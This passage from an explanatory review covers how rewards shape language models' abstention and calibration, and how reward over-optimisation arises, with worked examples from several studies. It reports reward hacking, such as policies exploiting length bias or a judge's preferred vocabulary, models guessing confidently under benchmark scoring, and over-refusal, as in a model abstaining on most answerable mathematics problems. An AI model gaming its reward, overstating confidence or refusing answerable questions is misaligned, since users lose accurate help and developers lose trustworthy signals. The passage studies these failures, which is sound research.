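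But that formula barely penalises the nonsense about the moon, and adding more bad reasons would never lower the score. A developer would need one score for how well the advice is supported and another for the quality of each reason, and a judge that can tell which reasons depend on one another.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier may be easier to adapt. Its developers found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and this is probably true of essays too. If a judge has to identify the exact "so" or "because" that fails, a second judge can check that specific inference. In the boiling-water answer, the first judge would have to point to "the reason is". But DeepSeek began with scores from mathematicians who shared a standard of proof. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice agreed on very little, and a verifier trained on their scores would reflect that disagreement.

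## The reward for admitting uncertainty

A judge can check facts and logic only when the model gives an answer. The model can also abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", but it will learn to do this only if abstaining earns a higher reward than guessing.

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. If a right answer scores 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, a guess scores 0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0. A model that is only 5% sure should also guess, because 0.05 is more than 0.

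Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. In general, if p is the probability of being right and L is the penalty for an error, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than a threshold t:

t = L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | What a 60% guess earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
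| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A reward for abstaining can replace the penalty. If abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, the threshold is again 75%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this reasoning in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) to explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. The paper also includes a mathematical result about pretraining, which does not depend on how abstention is scored.

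### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as the spelling of a plural. Others, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has never read the date can't work it out. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than:

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

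N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, concerns the responses to which the model assigns a fairly high probability. It is the difference between their share of the training text and their share of the model's own output. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, but this is unrelated to the confidence a model expresses in words.

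With 100 million training examples, 20% of which appear only once, and a δ of zero, the lowest possible error rate is about 18%. The share of facts that appear only once matters because, by a method of Alan Turing's, it estimates how often the next question will concern something the model has never seen. The result holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know".

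The result doesn't show that errors are inevitable, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes none, though its δ is large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but later training can change that. The result also doesn't explain some errors, such as the references to books and articles that models have often invented, even though people usually mention real publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model stores the facts poorly in such cases.

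### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive later training because of how benchmarks are scored. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks the team examined in mid-2025, only WildBench gave any, and even there guessing may score higher than abstaining. Under its scoring instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

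Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it makes more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to existing benchmarks and stating them in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. They tested it on four models from late 2025 or earlier, using a simple method for reducing errors in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

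| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

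A developer who looked only at accuracy, in the first column of scores, would reject the check for every model. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the question stated the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check. The small gains in the third column come from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

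Models respond to a stated penalty, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports an even weaker response from earlier models. Eleven of them never abstained on 1,273 medical questions under any of five penalty conditions, despite getting between 6% and 36% wrong. On harder, graduate-level questions, a penalty of 100 raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 5% to 21%. With that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, and GPT-4o is very unlikely to have been that sure on all of the 79% it still answered.

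The SimpleQA experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a method that reduces errors. It does not show how much benchmarks have influenced developers' choices, or that new scoring rules would change those choices. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers in their questions.

### Where a reward model places abstention

The Nature paper does not analyse reward models, and its argument may not apply to them because a reward model can give "I don't know" any score. The incentive to admit uncertainty therefore depends on how raters rank that answer against right and wrong ones.

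Suppose raters prefer a right answer to an abstention nine times in ten. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores the right answer ln(9), or 2.2, above the abstention. If raters notice most errors, they might prefer a wrong answer to an abstention only one time in five, which puts the wrong answer 1.4 below the abstention. The penalty for an error is then 0.63 times the reward for a right answer, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by guessing when it is more than 39% sure.

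If raters miss so many errors that they prefer wrong answers to abstentions 60% of the time, wrong answers score 0.4 above abstentions. The policy should then never abstain, even when its answer is certain to be wrong. This is a stronger incentive to guess than right-or-wrong scoring creates. Such a preference may be realistic, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked answers down far more for refusing than for factual errors.

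Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' ratings. They added a random confidence score to each answer from RewardBench, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two answers were identical apart from this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident one higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

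Models trained with PPO or DPO also gave higher confidence scores than the models they started from, whose scores varied more. The effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They say PPO generally increased this error, but in their results for Llama3-8B the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons.

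Better accuracy probably explains much of the improvement in calibration. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1 both before and after PPO, as they would if the model gave nearly 100% confidence for every answer, so the model did not become more cautious.

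One of the team's remedies removes the stated confidence from an answer before the reward model scores it, and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (c − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score, m is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Higher stated confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, this reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 and left accuracy at about 77%.

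However, the formula bases the reward for confidence on the reward model's score. If the reward model overrates a false answer, the policy gets a higher reward for stating it confidently. The reward is also linear in c, so it is always highest when the policy states 0% or 100% confidence, even if the policy has a 60% chance of being right.

### The hallucination tax

Replacing the reward model with an automatic check doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Shi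 and colleagues call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

In one of the paper's examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says the numbers start with 1, so the erased number must be 7. Without that detail, the numbers could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

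The proposed remedy replaces 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gives the model a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, 2023 AMC contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
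| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse, but the smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to do so. The losses on the AMC contest are less certain because it has only 40 problems. Accuracy fell more clearly when half of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B across the answerable tests.

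Shi and colleagues see the factual results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics, so a model that had started refusing factual questions in general would have scored just as well. Some of the training data may also have rewarded models for refusing problems they could have answered. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand and found that about 13% did not meet the team's standard, and some of those may still have had answers.

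This reward teaches a model to spot unanswerable questions, which is different from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. Refusing an answerable problem gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. If a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, refusing it has a higher expected reward than attempting it only when the model's chance of solving it, assuming it has an answer, is below about 11%.

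### Three rewards instead of two

A reward can address a model's ignorance directly by scoring abstentions differently from right answers and errors. Wang and colleagues, whose strict reward for long answers cut many supported claims, gave 1 for a right answer to a short question, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. Under this scheme, answering earns more on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. Even with this low threshold, Qwen3-4B's share of wrong answers on trivia questions fell from 66% to 19%, and its share of right answers rose from 34% to 41%. The models quickly learned to refuse. MiMo-7B's errors dropped sharply within about 40 training steps, and its accuracy improved noticeably only after that.

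*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. GRPO can apply this threshold without estimating probabilities. If a group of eight answers contains one abstention and seven errors, the abstention scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If the group contains one abstention, five right answers and two errors, the average is 0.375 and the abstention becomes less likely.

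The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The model abstained on the remaining questions.

| Training reward | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
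| +1 if right, otherwise −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| +1 right, 0 abstained, −1 wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. When answering from memory, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 5.7 points fewer right answers and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. The two-way model was therefore right on roughly 12% of the questions that the three-way model declined, far below the 50% threshold, so most of those abstentions scored better than guesses would have.

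Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is a, the threshold is (1 + a)/2. These results are from one set of questions, with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that a reward of 0 trains for. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, the last policy scores highest, at 0.03 points per question against −0.02 and −0.23 for the others. The best reward therefore depends on how harmful errors are in a particular use. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) lets the developer choose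 the abstention reward.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model trained for one threshold may be too cautious for a pub quiz and too bold for a question about drug doses. If it states a reliable probability instead, each user can apply their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR, whose reward is:

reward = a − (q − a)²

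Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.20 when it states 100% confidence, 0.36 when it states 60%, and 0 when it states 0%. When the stated confidence equals the model's chance of being right, p, the average reward is p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the reward.

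Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The scoring rule also needs a limit on its penalty, which the logarithmic score lacks. If that score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an honest 60% confidence would earn −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

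Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
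|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error alone can mislead, because a model that was right 63% of the time could bring it to zero by always stating 63% confidence. A second measure shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On HotpotQA, the model trained only on correctness scored 0.50. The model trained with both rewards scored 0.69, so its confidence was informative but far from decisive. Its calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

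### Refusing answerable questions

A model that refuses too often avoids errors but is of little use. R-Tuning, one of the methods Wei and colleagues used for comparison, has a model answer each training question 256 times and trains it to say "I don't know" if every answer is wrong. One model trained this way refused far too often. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of its training, it abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. It had received less reward when it abstained on a question it could have answered correctly, whereas in R-Tuning the questions to refuse were fixed in advance.

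Reinforcement learning can still produce blanket refusal if the penalty for wrong answers is too high. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a small Qwen model that was right on about 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered, which makes the break-even penalty 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The model kept answering when the penalty was below this level and stopped when it was four times this level. At the higher penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least about 90% likely to be right, so one that could tell easy problems from hard ones should still have answered the easy ones.

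Refusing also prevents improvement, because a policy that stops attempting problems gets no reward for solving them. Bottman and Oblomkov found that, close to the break-even point, the outcome can depend on whether the policy's attempts improve before it stops making them. They tested a solution on logic puzzles with two possible verdicts. One verdict always earned a reward, while the other earned a larger reward, but only with a valid justification. When the reward for the harder verdict started high and was cut later, the model continued to give that verdict on at least 67% of the puzzles where it was correct. Models trained with the lower reward from the start did so on at most 47%. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it as accuracy improves.

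When a model must either give a long answer in full or refuse, a refusal leaves out facts it could have stated correctly. Wang and colleagues counted a refusal to write a biography as a fully correct response. The share of Qwen3-4B's biographies that passed rose from 5% to 44%, but the model was refusing about 30% of requests, which could account for most of the gain. Luo and colleagues measured this loss of information with their F1 score, which penalizes missing information as well as errors. A method based on abstention lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 30.2 and the Llama model's from 61.5 to 24.2.

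Their own step-labelling method, calibration-aware generation, makes the choice for each step of the reasoning instead of the whole answer. It uses supervised training rather than a reward. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and the step is labelled "reliable" if a large enough share of them is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to leave out or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. The model learns from these examples, and smaller models then get further training from a stronger one.

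In a sample of 1,000 training examples, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. After training, the Llama model's F1 score was 71.8, well above both its starting score and the result of the abstention method. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from the model learning which claims VeriScore rates as supported.

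## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when training continues after a higher proxy reward has stopped bringing higher intended quality. The policy can then keep earning higher scores while its answers get worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, tests for this by checking whether the proxy reward rises while an independent measure of quality falls from one point in training to the next. The proxy reward alone isn't enough to detect the problem, because it also rises in a successful run.

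Over-optimisation happens to a policy during training. It differs from inaccuracy in a reward model, which is a fault in how the model ranks a given set of answers, whether or not anyone uses it to train a policy. A reward model that ranks nearly all ordinary answers correctly can still lead to over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reliably indicate quality, so testing the proxy reward on new prompts detects overfitting but not over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat both as cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. In overfitting, that measure is the score on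 a finite sample.

Researchers often call all of this reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists over-optimisation as a closely related term. The two terms are not quite interchangeable, because a policy can exploit a flaw in the reward from the start of training, or without any loss of quality.

### How a rare, bad answer wins

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose a developer could set the policy's probabilities directly. Moving a little probability to answer y changes the objective at a rate of r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still help. So log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and the best policy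 is:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more a small difference in reward matters.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature, which could be a confident tone, for example.

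| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward looks excellent on the starting model's answers. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and it ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers correctly. It scores only the bad answer wrongly, and the starting model hardly ever gives that answer. The next table applies the formula to these numbers.

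| β | Good | Fair | Bad | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks at a β of roughly 0.03. The good answer's reward is 0.14 above the fair one's, while the bad answer's is only 0.02 above the good one's. As β shrinks, the larger difference has a strong effect first, so the policy shifts from the fair answer towards the good one and quality improves. At still smaller values of β, the 0.02 difference shifts the policy from the good answer to the bad one, and below about 0.008 quality is worse than with no training.

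The example is sensitive to the exact weighting. If quality made up 62% of the reward instead of 60%, the good answer would have the highest reward, and training would favour it for any small β. Gans also proves that if the reward equals quality, training never lowers average quality, however weak the penalty.

Over-optimisation can happen without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 100 draws from the starting model above, the bad answer would appear at least once, and so be selected, 87% of the time. Changing a prompt can have a similar effect. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised a model judge's pass rate for written reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the share of reported defects that were real stayed the same.

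### Why the location of an error matters

Every score from a proxy reward can be wrong without doing harm. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals true quality plus a constant. If the constant is 5, every score is 5 points too high, but the differences between answers are correct, so the proxy and true quality have the same best policy.

Random noise is less harmless, since it wastes some of the training, but noise alone need not make quality fall. Suppose the proxy reward is quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

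variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is a real gain in quality, however high the score goes. Quality falls only when there are errors of another kind, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which they stop being better.

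An example from Wahi with five possible answers shows that over-optimisation can also begin immediately. In one version, two poor answers receive too high a reward, but the starting model gives them only 4% of the time. As the KL penalty weakens, average quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. In the other version, a worthless answer that the starting model already gives half the time receives a reward of 0.9, and quality falls from the start.

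The distance a policy has moved from its starting point is a poor measure of risk. Suppose the starting policy gives three equally good answers with equal probability, and the reward overrates one of them by a full point. If training raises the probability of one of the correctly scored answers to 70%, the KL divergence is 0.28 and the average overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. If training instead raises the probability of the overrated answer to 40%, the KL divergence is only 0.013, but the average overestimate rises to 0.40.

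### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

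The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n:  gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning:  gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The gold score is zero for the starting model. Broadly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the reward model's errors offset the gains. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where it reaches a²/(4b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, quality would peak at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 150 answers. Halving b would double both the peak quality and the value of d at which it occurs. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

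As proxy reward models got larger, b fell smoothly, so quality peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

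Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL distances aren't comparable between the two methods. The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that this curve had half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

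The original experiment used a gold model in place of human raters. It measures how a proxy departs from that model, but not whether the model reflects what people want. If raters make mistakes, such as preferring convincing wrong answers, real quality could start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

### How far the ratings allow training to go

Gao and colleagues couldn't find as clean a rule for the amount of data as for the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain in quality is at most:

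σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are candidates for a given prompt. The gain at first grows with the square root of K, as in the earlier curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit on the gain and exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

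To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach by best-of-n sampling from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

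If the gain were proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%. The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root of log M was clearly better only for the larger proxies.

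The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the amount of data. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain probably came from this variety, and a developer who collects more ratings on the same prompts may see a smaller gain. The team only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train any policies, so it has confirmed the rule for the amount of data but not the shape of the decline during training.

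### Longer answers

The best-documented way to raise a score without improving much else is to write longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. An increase within a group can't come from longer answers, so it shows how much of the gain had another source.

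| Questions | Average length in tokens | Share of the reward gain within length groups | Preferred to the starting model, normal reward | Preferred to the starting model, length reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On the general questions, almost the entire gain in reward came from longer answers. For the last column, the team discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the learned reward.

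This doesn't mean that only length mattered. When the team drew eight answers to each WebGPT question from the starting model and kept the longest, a judge preferred the result to an ordinary answer only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept that policy from adding repetitive filler, so it had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target. The study used language models in place of human judges, and they may favour long answers too. It therefore shows that the reward rose mostly through length, but not that quality fell.

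The reward models were the main source of the problem. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, while the reward model predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. Balancing the training data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation. But accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the original reward model had evidently learned mostly to reward length.

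Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model was no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually chose the long correct answer over the wrong one. Several recent models ranked the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

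Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's length bias without retraining it. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates long correct answers from short ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap between long and short answers and left accuracy about the same. The method worked less well for more complex biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

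Fixing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Once length was penalised, training raised the reward by increasing the model's stated confidence instead.

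Developers usually test such fixes by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even for someone who knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that a policy gives after training. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell which kind they were. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward and reporting any change in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

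### The goblins

An odder drift occurred in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4, and by then the company had identified where most of the uses of "goblin" occurred.

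ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, one reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the answers with those words higher.

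The case shows that a reward meant for playfulness can favour a particular word that often accompanies it. It is not evidence that raters liked goblins, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether the reward's scores came from human ratings, a model applying instructions, or something else.

Training applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also reused some of the models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more common. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

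OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding agent. An occasional mention of a goblin does little harm, and OpenAI published no measurements of whether answers got worse overall, so this is a documented drift rather than a measured case of over-optimisation. The drift took months to trace even though its symptom was a conspicuous word that anyone could count, and a slight tendency to overstate evidence would be much harder to notice.

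### What the remedies achieve

The standard precaution is to limit how far the policy can move from its starting point, usually with a larger KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this acted like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a larger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising its peak. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

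A larger penalty can also lower quality. When Singhal and colleagues tripled its weight, answers on WebGPT shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated judges preferred the original policy's answers in 55% to 57% of comparisons across the three tasks. The right setting is easier to find when over-optimisation is obvious. For example, Chen, Asai and colleagues tripled a much smaller penalty to stop a policy from collecting factual rewards with very short, uninformative answers. In general, a developer can find the point where quality peaks only by measuring quality separately from the reward.

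The penalty also has little effect on a narrow habit. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and training raises that rate by 175%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.001, so with a β of 0.1 the penalty is about 0.0001 points of reward. Almost any preference for goblins in the reward would outweigh that.

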